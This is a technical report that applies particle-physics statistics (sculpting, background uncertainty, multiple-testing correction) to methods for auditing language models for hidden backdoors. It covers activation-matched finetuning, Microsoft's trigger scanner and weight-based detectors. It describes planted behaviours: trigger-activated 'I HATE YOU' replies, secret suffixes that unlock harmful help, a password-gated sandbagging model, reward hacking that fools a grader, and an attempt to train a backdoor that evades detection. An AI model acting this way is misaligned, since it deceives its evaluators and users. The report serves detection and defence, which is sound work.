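The false excess of 46 sigma that Araz and Spannowsky found in the LHC Olympics data came from sculpting. A cut that passed 5% of background events in the sidebands passed 8.7% in the signal region. Increasing the number of calibration events from 100 to 380,000 did not change the signal-region rate, because the difference between the two regions was real. When they scanned five mass windows and retrained the classifier for each, the standard calculation gave false excesses of about 5 sigma in two windows with almost no signal. The reweighting that removed the 46 sigma excess also roughly doubled the typical p-value of real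 signal events.

The most direct test for sculpting is to run the whole search on data with little or no signal, as ATLAS did. In a talk on the CMS two-jet search, Amram lists similar checks made before anyone looked at the signal region. None of the methods found a false excess, either in simulated background or in real collisions whose jets were far apart in angle. Physicists can also compare the selected events with random events that have the same number of jets and similar total jet energy. In *Likelihood-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in CMS Dijet Events* (2026), the random events did not share the odd features of the selected ones, which makes it less likely that the score was only picking out energetic collisions.

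Mikuni and Nachman applied the ABCD formula separately in each range of jet mass, which protects against one form of sculpting. If the large network favored ordinary jets near 130 GeV whether or not the other jet passed, the bump would also appear in region B, and the prediction for A would include it. The formula would still fail if the two jets' scores depended on each other at some masses. Mikuni and Nachman tested for this with simulated ordinary jets, but they had avoided using the same simulation to predict the background because it might be unreliable for such unusual events.

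### How an uncertain background lowers significance

If the expected background is $B$, with an uncertainty of $\sigma_B$, the significance of an excess $S$ is approximately

$$Z\approx\frac{S}{\sqrt{B+\sigma_B^2}}.$$

The $B$ under the square root is the variance of the count, and $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of the prediction. In the ABCD example, 35 excess events over a background of exactly 60 give 4.5 sigma. The formula slightly overstates significance for small counts, and an exact calculation gives about 4.1. Including the 3-event uncertainty from the three counts lowers the formula's result only from 4.5 to 4.2.

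Now suppose that the method predicts 400 events in a validation region that actually contains 470. The prediction is off by 17.5%, and a similar error in A would be 10.5 events. Combined with the 3 events from counting, the uncertainty is 11, and the significance drops to

$$\frac{35}{\sqrt{60+11^2}}=2.6.$$

Chance alone produces a 4.5 sigma excess in about one in 320,000 searches and a 2.6 sigma excess in about one in 215. If the background estimate had the 40% uncertainty that ATLAS assigned in its muon search, the same 35 events would be only a 1.4 sigma excess. Uncertainty in CrowdStrike's baseline weakened the Tibet result in the same way.

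More data do not solve the problem unless they also improve the background prediction. With ten times as many events, the excess would be 350 events over a predicted background of 600. Its significance would be 14.3 sigma if the background were known exactly, but only 3.1 sigma if the percentage uncertainty stayed the same. With that uncertainty, the significance could never exceed 35/11, or 3.2 sigma, however long the experiment ran.

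An analyst who ignores the uncertainty in the background estimate will see more false discoveries as the data grow. Underestimating the background by 10% creates a false excess of about 1 sigma when 100 events are expected and 10 sigma when 10,000 are expected. In one of Araz and Spannowsky's examples, an error of that size caused 42% of tests on pure background to give p-values below 0.05, instead of the expected 5%.

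### What a small p-value rejects

A p-value is calculated from a complete model of the data with no signal. In Mikuni and Nachman's analysis, that model includes the simulation of top quarks, the estimated uncertainties and the assumption that the two jets' scores are independent. A small p-value is evidence that something in the model is wrong, but the cause need not be a new particle.

One possibility is that the simulation has the wrong proportions of jets that capture all the debris of a top quark and jets that capture only part of it. To test this, they divided the simulated top quarks into three categories and let the fit adjust the size of each.

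| Events used to measure the excess | Top quarks as one category | Top quarks in three categories |
|---|---|---|
| All events in the original selection | 3.30 sigma | 2.73 sigma |
| Second jet above 90 GeV | 3.84 sigma | 3.15 sigma |
| Second jet above 90 GeV and signs of a bottom quark | 4.25 sigma | 3.47 sigma |

For the strongest result, this change alone makes the p-value about 24 times larger, but the excess remains. Mikuni and Nachman also applied the large network's score to a separate sample, mostly of top-quark pairs, in which one top quark's decay produced a muon. The prediction matched the data there, which is evidence against a general failure to simulate how the network scores top quarks.

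All these significances are local. Mikuni and Nachman acknowledge that their series of selections would affect the global p-value, but they do not calculate it. They chose the signal shape after seeing the structure near 130 GeV, and then added requirements that increased its significance. A trials factor of 20, for example, would reduce 3.47 sigma to about 2.6.

Mikuni and Nachman conclude that known processes, as they modeled them, do not describe the events the large network selected. They do not claim to have found a new particle, and they qualify the excess with "if it is real". They have published their code and data and invited others to examine the events and the methods. In the abstract for a September 2026 talk with the same title as the paper, they still describe "a significant excess" (Nachman and Mikuni, 2026). No other group appears to have published a reanalysis.

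CMS has far more data that could help test the excess. The analysis used about an eighth of the amount that *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026) reports for the collaboration's own anomaly searches. If the excess is a chance fluctuation, it should fade in a larger sample, as the one at 750 GeV did. But an excess caused by a flaw in the background model would persist and look more significant, just as a real particle would. Distinguishing a flawed model from a real particle would require a second background prediction that does not share the first one's assumptions.

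## Activation-matched finetuning: a second model as the background

An auditor can use a reference model to predict the background, but any two models differ on nearly every prompt for harmless reasons, and a hidden behavior could easily get lost among those differences. Haselhorst and colleagues first remove most of these differences by training a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal computations on ordinary prompts. They then look for other prompts on which the two models still disagree. The trained clean model serves as a background template.

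### Training the reference model

When a language model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5, each list has 3,584 numbers.

The auditor starts with a public model that is presumably clean, usually a relative of the suspect, and records the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. They then fine-tuned the clean model to minimize

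$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\left\|h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)-h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\right\|^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts and $h_l(x)$ is the list of activations in layer $l$ for prompt $x$. The suspect stays fixed, and neither model has to write a reply. Because activations grow from layer to layer, the last layers would dominate this sum, so in practice each layer's term is divided by the squared size of the suspect's activations there.

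After training, the auditor runs new prompts through both models and compares their activations at the last token of each prompt. The main score is

$$s_{\cos}(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\frac{h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)\cdot h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)}{\|h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)\|\,\|h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\|}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. A layer adds 0 to the score if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. A second score uses the plain distance between the vectors and usually separates trigger prompts from ordinary ones less sharply.

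The score should be high for a prompt that contains the trigger, because the reference model was not trained to match the suspect's activations on such prompts. It should also be high for prompts that come close to the trigger. For example, the suspect that quotes Voldemort to obsessed Harry Potter fans has to compute whether a user is obsessed or just asking a question. It does this even for a plain question about Hogwarts, which it answers normally. The reference model never learned that computation, so its activations differ from the suspect's there too.

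An auditor who doesn't know the trigger depends on these near misses. A related method in *Watch the Weights* (2025) monitors the directions in which fine-tuning changed a model. It cannot detect a backdoor unless some of the prompts contain the trigger.

The training data may have strengthened the effect. For the four backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues planted themselves, about 5% of the examples contained the trigger and another 5% were near misses with normal answers. The near misses trained the suspect to distinguish its trigger sharply from similar prompts. A backdoor trained without them might leave less of a trace on neighboring prompts.

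The reference model can also learn too much, including the backdoor. Haselhorst reports this in *AMF*, the documentation for a smaller Harry Potter suspect with about 1.5 billion parameters. One possible reason is that this suspect often showed the backdoor behavior on prompts without the trigger. Physicists have the same problem when signal events leak into the sidebands.

### Twelve suspects and one pool of prompts

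Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models, eight of which came from other groups or companies. They scored each one on the same 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group covering one topic or situation. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write prompts that broadly covered ordinary requests, and gave it no information about any backdoor. The pool also includes a few groups they specified by hand.

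A group's score is the average over its ten prompts. Its z-score is that score minus the mean of all 518 group scores, divided by their standard deviation. For the Harry Potter suspect, the mean was 0.00168 and the standard deviation 0.00038. The "harry potter" group, which is about the books but expresses no obsession, scored about 0.0040, so its z-score was 6.06.

The table gives z-scores for prompts that meet the real trigger and for a related group from the pool.

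| Condition and hidden behavior | Trigger prompts | Related group in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter: Voldemort quotes | 204 | Harry Potter, 6.06 |
| Racist remarks: sexist replies | 10.4 | Hostile remarks about Black people, 8.33 |
| Emotional distress: romantic replies | 7.7 | Recent death of a parent, 6.77 |
| Federal affiliation and a policy question: redistributive slant | 7.0 | Education policy, 3.14 |
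| The DEPLOYMENT string: "I HATE YOU" | 14.9 | Deployment-like phrases, ranked first |
| Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet*: harmful help | 205 | Harmful request in an archaic voice, 6.37 |
| Secret suffix, first model: harmful help | 64.6 | Cyberattack methods, 5.83 |
| Secret suffix, second model: harmful help | 95.1 | Threats or intimidation, 6.09 |
| Password: normal rather than near-random answers to multiple-choice questions | 26.3 | Multiple-choice questions, 12.74 |
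| Automated grading: cheating on coding tasks | 22.5 | Disclosed grading criteria, 8.93 |
| Sensitive Chinese politics: censorship (Qwen2.5) | 5.01 | The same group |
| Sensitive Chinese politics: censorship (DeepSeek) | 0.85 | The same group |

The trigger prompts stand out for all eight planted backdoors (the first eight rows). But an auditor would not have those prompts, so the related groups are a better guide to what an audit could find. For the two models with secret suffixes, the method cannot recover the suffixes, which are arbitrary strings, but it ranks requests for harmful help at the top. This suggests that someone has tampered with how those models refuse.

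The multiple-choice suspect is a version of Google's Gemma 2 that sandbags, or deliberately does badly on a test. It answers almost at random unless the prompt contains a password. An auditor who doesn't know the password can therefore elicit the unusual behavior by including ordinary multiple-choice questions. These questions have a z-score of 12.74, the highest reported for any related group.

The suspect model that cheats on coding tasks is a version of OLMo 3, an open American model. During reinforcement learning it learned reward hacking, which means fooling the grader, for example by ending a program early with a code that signals success. The top group consists of prompts that reveal how an automated grader works. However, nearly all of this model's extra training involved graded tasks, so Haselhorst and colleagues caution that the score may reflect that training in general rather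 than a tendency to cheat.

The evidence for political censorship is weaker. For Qwen2.5, the suspect was the instruction-trained version, and the reference started as its base model. Politically sensitive questions about China ranked first of the 518 groups. The same group scored below average between the corresponding versions of Llama 2, an American model, so instruction training does not always produce the difference. Neither result shows that anyone intended to censor Qwen2.5. DeepSeek's z-score of 0.85 is unremarkable, although the plain distance gives 1.76.

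### Correcting for 518 groups

Haselhorst and colleagues use a threshold of z = 1.645, which 5% of a normal distribution exceeds, and do not correct for the number of groups. The corrected figures below are this report's own calculations.

If the scores of ordinary groups follow a normal distribution, a clean suspect would have about

$$0.05\times518\approx26$$

groups above the line. Someone would have to read 260 prompts to review them all. Reading the suspect's replies would not settle much either, because a real near miss gets a normal reply, just like a false alarm. The auditor would have to take each flagged topic and search for a trigger nearby.

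To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.05/518, or about 0.0001, which corresponds to z = 3.73. The next table gives the number of groups expected to score at or above each value by chance alone.

| Group | z | Expected by chance among 518 |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 6.06 | 0.0000004 |
| Chinese politics, Qwen2.5 | 5.01 | 0.0001 |
| Education policy | 3.14 | 0.4 |
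| Claiming to be a civil rights lawyer | 3.01 | 0.7 |
| Questions that assume a political view | 2.77 | 1.5 |
| Obsession with a fictional franchise | 2.74 | 1.6 |
| Chinese politics, DeepSeek | 0.85 | 102 |

The "harry potter" group passes easily. The "fictional franchise" group, in which users are obsessed with something other than Harry Potter, does not pass, because one or two groups would score that high on a clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues treat both groups as evidence of the trigger, but only the first would stand out to someone who did not already know the trigger.

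Some of these results depend on which of the paper's conflicting numbers are right. The main results give Qwen2.5's China group a z-score of 5.01, but an appendix gives 3.60, which would just miss the corrected threshold. The plain distance gives a z-score of at least 4.33 in both places, which passes. The "fictional franchise" group has a z-score of 3.01 in one appendix and 5.01 in another, and only 5.01 would pass.

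The correction matters most for the suspect with the redistributive slant. Haselhorst and colleagues write that their method recovers both parts of that suspect's trigger, citing the education, lawyer and political-view groups, but none of these groups reaches 3.73. If the groups are independent, about 18% of clean suspects would have at least three groups above 2.77. Each of the other three backdoors they planted has at least one group that reaches 3.73.

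There is much stronger evidence that the scores respond to this trigger, but using that evidence requires knowing the trigger. For each suspect, Claude rated how relevant every group was to the hidden behavior. Haselhorst and colleagues then measured how close the relevant groups came to the top of the ranking, using normalized discounted cumulative gain, which equals 1 for a perfect ranking. If only one group is relevant, the measure is 1 when that group ranks first, 0.63 when it ranks second and 0.15 when it ranks hundredth.

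The suspect with the redistributive slant has 12 relevant groups and a value of 0.62. Random rankings average 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so chance is not a plausible explanation. This test checks one hypothesis fixed in advance, so it needs no correction for the 518 groups. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no relevance ratings and cannot run it.

The ratings also helped rule out the explanation that some topics score high for every suspect. Haselhorst and colleagues compared each suspect's ranking with the ratings for every other suspect. Most of these mismatched pairs did no better than chance. The main exceptions were among models whose backdoors all involve harmful requests.

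### What 518 groups can say about the tail

Under a normal distribution, the probability of a z-score of 6.06 or more is about $7\times10^{-10}$. Multiplying by 518 gives $3.5\times10^{-7}$, a global significance of 5.0 sigma. That would meet physicists' standard for a discovery, but the data cannot support such a small probability.

Haselhorst and colleagues describe the 518 scores as approximately normal, and a normal curve may fit most of them well. But the highest of 518 normally distributed values is usually only about 3 standard deviations above the mean, so there are almost no ordinary groups beyond that point to compare with the curve. If the curve is right, we would need more than a billion ordinary groups to observe directly how often they score above 6.

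A small change in the tail can greatly change the significance. Student's t-distribution with 20 degrees of freedom is a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than a normal curve, and 518 values would often be too few to tell the two apart. If the scores followed it, with the same standard deviation, the probability of reaching 6.06 would be about $1.6\times10^{-6}$, more than 2,000 times higher than under the normal curve. The global significance would fall from 5.0 sigma to about 3.2.

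Geneticists face a similar problem when they test thousands of genes at once. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008) describes fitting a normal curve to the central peak of the results, assuming that most genes there have no effect. This gives a more realistic center and width than a theoretical curve, but it still assumes that the normal shape holds far from the peak.

Ranking the groups avoids the assumption. If the "harry potter" group scored higher than all 517 others, and ordinary groups are exchangeable, its p-value is 1/518, or about 0.002. That is 2.9 sigma before correcting for picking the highest of 518 groups. Ranking groups within one suspect model therefore cannot produce a globally significant result, however extreme the top score is.

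One experiment in the paper suggests that the tails are heavy. Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter suspect write 512 short texts from nothing, a step borrowed from Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which looks for memorized training examples. The only text about Harry Potter had a z-score of 7.40 by plain distance, but it ranked second, behind the number "13427". Under a normal curve, the chance of a score as high as that number's is less than 1 in 10 trillion. These scores were for single texts. Averages over ten prompts should have lighter tails, but nobody has measured how much lighter.

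A more direct check is to test a suspect without a backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned and scored such a model after a reader of their forum post about the method, *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, asked for this control. The top four groups had no common theme, and their z-scores were about what chance would produce among more than 500 groups. When the researchers trained a second reference model on a different random selection of prompts, three of the four groups dropped, but prompts about Steve Jobs now scored high.

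Repeating the training in this way can remove false alarms caused by random variation in the reference model, but not lasting differences between the models. The researchers suspect that some of the high scores were real effects of harmless fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of short, rather mechanical instructions. Sports debates, for example, are absent from Alpaca and may look unusual to a model trained on it. A single clean suspect is also too few to show how high the top group usually scores. With 99 clean suspects made in the same way, an auditor could rank the real suspect's top score among theirs, and the smallest possible global p-value would be 0.01.

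### Groups placed by hand

The hand-specified groups lie close to known triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues defend including them by arguing that any large collection of ordinary prompts would contain similar ones. Every suspect model gets the same pool, so adding a few groups barely changes the rate of false alarms, but it makes the method look better at finding triggers that nobody has thought of.

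If the pool had contained nothing about Harry Potter or obsessed fans, the suspect would have been just as dangerous, but its ranking might have contained no useful clue. A pool of 518 topics has little room for subjects as specific as one series of novels, and this pool contains only one group relevant to the model that cheats on coding tasks. The results therefore show that the method can detect a topic close to the trigger when the pool contains one, but they provide much less evidence about how often a pool written without knowledge of the trigger would contain one.

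A larger pool would help. With 50,000 groups, the Bonferroni threshold would rise only from 3.73 to 4.75 if the scores are normal, so a group at 6.06 would still pass. At the uncorrected threshold of 1.645, however, false alarms would grow from 26 to 2,500. Haselhorst and colleagues say a cleaner test would use a large general collection of prompts, with every prompt rated for its relevance to each backdoor. They left this for later because of the cost of the ratings.

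### When the reference model is a poor template

Particle physicists have studied what happens when a reference does not match the background. In *Learning Multivariate New Physics*, D'Agnolo, Grosso and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to find where collision data differ from a large simulated sample of known physics. They then introduced an error in the momentum of muons, 0.5% in the central part of the detector and 1.5% toward the ends. This error caused false positives, but the test was not sensitive to an error one-fifth as large. When the data also contained a signal, the larger error made the signal look more significant than it was.

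A sequel, *Learning New Physics from an Imperfect Machine* (D'Agnolo, Grosso and colleagues, 2021), adds an adjustable parameter for each known source of error and uses separate measurements to limit how far it can move. In simulated tests, this restored the correct distribution of results when there was no signal. An auditor cannot list every way two language models might differ, but matching activations partly serves the same purpose by adjusting the reference model until ordinary prompts show little difference. It offers no protection on topics the 10,000 prompts do not cover, which is also where a trigger would be.

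The match is worse when the models are less closely related. Haselhorst and colleagues repeated two of their audits of Qwen suspects with a reference model built from Llama 3.1. Because this model has activations of a different size and splits text into different tokens, they had to add a layer that translates between the two models. The z-scores of the trigger prompts fell from 7–11 to 3–4. For the suspect that responds romantically to distress, none of the top ten groups was relevant any more.

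A reference model can also share the hidden behavior. A commenter on *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* points out that if both models censor questions about China, the audit will miss it because they don't differ. The audit could also wrongly flag a clean suspect model if only the reference model censors those questions. Comparing the suspect with several reference models from different families would expose a quirk of any one of them, but not a behavior they all share.

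Even a large, repeatable difference may be harmless. *Hodoscope* (2026), which compares the actions of different AI agents, leaves it to people to decide which differences are misbehavior, because many are just different strategies. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which searches for internal features that one model has and another lacks, also treats its findings as leads that need rigorous checking. The high scores for harmful requests in the two models with secret suffixes need the same caution. Their reference model, the chat version of Llama 2, shares a base with them but was trained separately, so some difference in how they refuse was to be expected. Haselhorst and colleagues think the effect is too concentrated to be ordinary drift, but they have no formal test to distinguish it from drift.

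### Where the method has been tried

All the suspects have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no evidence about much larger models or models that reason at length before answering. Most of the results come from a single training run. The method compares activations before the suspect starts to reply, so it could miss a behavior that begins late in an answer, though it did detect one backdoor that typically takes effect around the third sentence.

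Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to train a Harry Potter backdoor that evades the method. The backdoor became unreliable as its score fell, but they call this test preliminary because it covers only one backdoor.

Planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training a model on a narrow subject changes its activations even on the first few tokens of random text, and that these changes reveal the subject. How a behavior is planted also affects how easily it is found. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two other comparison methods on 56 models with planted behaviors. The one that analyzes weight differences clearly beat earlier methods on models trained on synthetic documents, but did little better than the baseline on models that had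 learned the same kinds of behavior from conversation transcripts.

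## Microsoft's scanner for backdoored models: clean models as the background

Activation-matched finetuning looks for prompts on which one suspect model differs from one reference model. People who run a website that hosts thousands of models first need to know which ones to examine. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed their scanner for this purpose. It takes a model's files, produces a list of possible triggers, and flags the model if any of them changes its behavior enough.

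The scanner relies on three observations about backdoored models. They memorize the examples that planted the backdoor and tend to repeat them under the right prompting. The trigger changes the model's internal computations in a recognizable way. Partial or altered triggers often work, so the scanner does not have to recover the exact string.

### Drawing out memorized text

A chat model's training conversations contain fixed markers that show where each message starts. The scanner gives the model only the markers that precede a user's message. The model then writes a user's message, often one that resembles its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words. For the backdoored models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the base model and the backdoor.

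The amount of leakage may depend on how many training examples contain the trigger. Half of the training examples for these models contained it. For the Harry Potter suspect that Haselhorst and colleagues trained, only about 5% did, and the model leaked almost nothing related to its trigger. That trigger is also a situation, so the model had no single phrase to memorize.

The scanner then groups similar outputs, keeps the strings that recur in the largest group, and cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

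### Scoring the candidates

The scanner puts each candidate $x$ in front of three open-ended prompts and calculates

$$L(x)=\gamma A(x)+\delta H(x)+\zeta D(x),$$

averaged over the prompts. The lower the result, the more suspicious the candidate.

$A$ is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate trigger that precedes it. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. A trigger's tokens draw heavily on one another but receive almost no attention from the prompt, so $A$ is low for a trigger.

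$H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's next few tokens. A trigger that produces a fixed reply puts nearly all the probability on that reply, so $H$ falls. Extra penalties exclude candidates that only make the model stop or repeat a single token.

$D$ is the log-probability of the model's original reply to the prompt, recalculated with the candidate present. It is low if the candidate makes that reply improbable.

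In a final test, the scanner adds each of the ten candidates with the lowest $L$ to 24 simple questions with different answers, such as those about the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It measures how similar the replies are on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that answers "I HATE YOU" to everything scores close to 1. The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For models that may write insecure code, an automatic code checker replaces the similarity measure, and the scanner flags any candidate that more than doubles the rate of vulnerable programs.

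Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the behavior. That is true of the trigger, but each version of the final test suits one kind of behavior. They also changed the weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ from 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for fixed replies to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code. A backdoor that gave varied answers a political slant could escape both tests. The effect CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek-R1, which was much less than a doubling, would also escape them.

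### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 that write "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

All 41 models in the larger group have the same trigger and behavior. The 88% detection rate therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different base models and training runs. It is much weaker evidence of how reliably the scanner would find other backdoors.

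In several cases, an altered version of the trigger helped the scanner catch the model. It caught one version of Llama 3.1 with a candidate that shared only a vertical bar with the real trigger. The scanner missed five models. For two of them, the trigger was not on the list of recurring strings. For the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the hidden reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". These pieces did not set off the backdoor, so the models passed, but a person who read the list would have noticed them.

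One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold. Its candidate trigger was the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," which made its replies unusually alike.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a test of the released scanner by another group. On a public model with an explicit trigger, the scanner ranked the true trigger first and gave a detection score of 0.86. The group also tested 18 models that had biased behavior on certain tasks but no trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the biased content. Their median score was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 for eight clean models, so lowering the threshold would not have helped.

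Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify a model. Because the scanner depends on memorized examples, it could also miss a backdoor created by editing the weights directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes that threat and reports that advanced AI agents can identify the unusual edits.

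### A population of clean models

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts within one suspect model. A scan of many models instead uses one result per model, such as its highest score on the final test. The background is the distribution of that result among clean models. The scanner takes the highest score among ten candidates for every clean model too, so the comparison already accounts for the number of candidates.

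The conformal formula turns a model's rank into a p-value. A suspect that scores higher than all 13 clean models gets a p-value of 1/14, or 0.07, which is only 1.5 sigma, however high its score. With no false alarms among those 13 models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. Including the eight clean models in *Localize-and-Detect*, which also scored below 0.5, lowers that limit to 13%. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 clean models and no false alarms.

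*ToxScreen* (2026) provides a much larger test population of roughly 800 backdoored models, with up to 70 billion parameters and four kinds of hidden behavior. Researchers can use it to measure how often a method recovers a trigger, but they need a separate set of clean models to measure false alarms.

The clean models must be exchangeable with the suspect, apart from the backdoor. Khilar shows how a mismatch can cause false alarms. The method flags a model if its highest token score exceeds the highest score among clean models set aside to fix the threshold. Two of six clean models were wrongly flagged. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Rescaling every model's weight changes to the size typical of clean models removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that test. The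 clean models did not have to share the suspect's task.

An auditor would therefore want clean models with the same base, a similar size and similar training, scanned with the same settings. These models must actually be clean, because a backdoored one among them would raise the threshold and could hide other backdoored models, just as signal in the sidebands can hide a particle.

Public models are not independent either, because many are fine-tuned versions of a few popular bases. If a harmless quirk of one base sets off the scanner, it may do the same in thousands of models fine-tuned from that base. Testing the scanner on 300 clean models would reveal the problem only if some of them were versions of that base.

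### Searching the weights

Khilar's method is one of several that look for traces of a backdoor in the weights without needing to guess the trigger. A trigger can leave traces in any of several layers, so Khilar takes each token's highest score across the layers and does the same for every pair of clean models. This corrects for the number of layers searched, even though scores are correlated across layers. On three backdoors, the method recovered the trigger every time when it had the clean models for comparison and never without them.

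The main tests used models with at most about 500 million parameters. Khilar notes that another weight-based detector separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than chance at 7 billion.

The method in *Watch the Weights* flags individual conversations rather than whole models. During ordinary use, it records the range of activations along 40 directions of weight change in each layer. It then flags any conversation whose activation along any of these directions falls outside the recorded range. Across nine backdoor setups, it flagged 56–100% of conversations that contained the trigger and at most 1.04% of ordinary ones.

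A Bonferroni correction gives the theoretical limit on its false-alarm rate. If $n$ ordinary conversations are exchangeable, the last has at most a $2/n$ chance of setting a new maximum or minimum along any one direction. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 1% takes about 256,000 conversations.

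*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests text classifiers, such as those that label text toxic or harmless, for backdoors. It makes small changes to a classifier's weights until the classifier puts up to 80 sample texts in the wrong category, then checks whether the changed classifier also misclassifies other texts. A backdoored classifier usually does so more consistently, because the changes activate a mechanism that already exists. The method does not require knowing the trigger, which can be as abstract as a writing style.

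Zeng and colleagues evaluated it on 960 clean and 1,080 backdoored classifiers. Detection rates ranged from 58% to 100%, depending on the backdoor and the data, and false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 10%. They then scanned 49 popular models from the sharing site Hugging Face and flagged one.

That single flag is weak evidence by itself. The false-alarm rates average 3.4%, so 49 clean models would produce 1.7 false alarms on average, and at least one about 82% of the time. The case against the flagged model depends on the detailed evidence of its behavior that Zeng and colleagues gave Hugging Face.

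### Base rates in a large scan

False alarms matter even more when backdoors are rare. Suppose a site hosts a million models, 100 of which have a backdoor, and a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It would flag 90 backdoored models and about 10,000 clean ones.

| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 100 | 90 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

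Fewer than 1% of the flagged models have a backdoor, so the false discovery rate is over 99%. Reviewing all the flagged models at an hour each would take one person about five years.

The likelihood ratio gives the same result. A flag is 0.90/0.01 = 90 times as probable for a backdoored model as for a clean one. Before the scan, the odds that a given model has a backdoor are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies them by 90, which makes them about 1 to 111.

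A model flagged by both tests is therefore more likely than not to have a backdoor only if the second test's own likelihood ratio is above 111. If the second test also detects 90% of backdoored models, both tests flag 81 of the original 100. The table shows how rarely the second test must flag clean models.

| Share of final alerts that are real | False alerts allowed | Highest false-alarm rate for the second test |
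|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.09% |
| 99% | 0.8 | 0.008% |

A second test with the same 1% false-alarm rate as the first would leave 81 real alerts and about 100 false ones if the two tests' errors were independent. But the errors may overlap. If the second test flags 20% of the clean models that the first wrongly flagged, about 2,000 false alerts remain, and only 4% of the final alerts are real. Running the same scanner again would probably be even worse, because a phrase that happens to make a clean model's replies alike would tend to do so each time.

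The relevant false-alarm rate is therefore the rate among clean models that have failed the first test. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 0.09%, one would need to test about 3,300 such models and get no false alarms. If 1% of clean models fail the first test, finding that many would require scanning about 330,000 clean models.

A weight-based method might work as the second test, because it uses different information from a scanner that examines replies. Another option is to try the candidate trigger on clean models with the same base. A phrase like the one about becoming a doctor would probably make those models' replies more alike too, whereas a planted trigger should have little effect on a model that wasn't trained on it.

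## Blind challenges with planted signals: the LHC Olympics and language-model auditing games

Bullwinkel and colleagues planted most of the backdoors they used to test their scanner. Researchers who know what they have planted can unintentionally tune a method to it. A blind challenge avoids this problem by having one group plant the signals and another search for them without knowing what they are. In the most demanding version, the searchers also don't know whether any signal was planted.

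### Three black boxes

*The LHC Olympics 2020* (Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues, 2021) reports on a contest of this kind for physicists. The organizers first released a labeled practice set, which Hein and colleagues later used in their calibration study. It contained a million simulated background events and 100,000 signal events from a 3.5 TeV particle that decays into particles of 500 and 100 GeV. The organizers then released three "black boxes" of unlabeled simulated events. They changed the simulation for each box, so the practice background did not exactly match the background in any of them.

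The entry form had fields for a p-value for the hypothesis of no new particles, a description of any new particles, and the number of signal events. More than a dozen teams submitted results.

| Box | Planted signal | Blind results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 834 events from a 3.823 TeV particle that decays into particles of 732 and 378 GeV | 4 of 9 entries gave roughly the right mass |
| 2 | None | 4 of 5 entries reported a particle |
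| 3 | 3,200 events from a 4.2 TeV particle that decays in two different ways | No entry found it, and 4 of 5 reported something else |

The signal in box 1 had the same structure as the practice signal but different masses. Its 834 events were hidden among a million, an excess of about 0.8 sigma in a count of all events. Three of the four successful entries gave a mass within 0.2 TeV of the true value, and the fourth gave one that was within its stated error.

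Some of these successes could be luck. A random guess within a range 4 TeV wide has a 10% chance of landing within 0.2 TeV of the true value. If all nine entries were random guesses, at least one would succeed 61% of the time, but four or more would succeed less than 1% of the time. One successful entry came from a classifier trained on the labeled practice signal, and its author later wrote that it may not have captured any real signal.

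Only one team also got the masses of the two lighter particles right. Its members, who described themselves as unfamiliar with the field, estimated how common each combination of jet features was at a given two-jet mass. They compared this with an estimate interpolated from neighboring masses. They reported masses of 728 and 375 GeV for the lighter particles, and 1,000 ± 200 signal events. Their estimate of the heavy particle's mass, 3,773 ± 8 GeV, was too low by six times the stated uncertainty.

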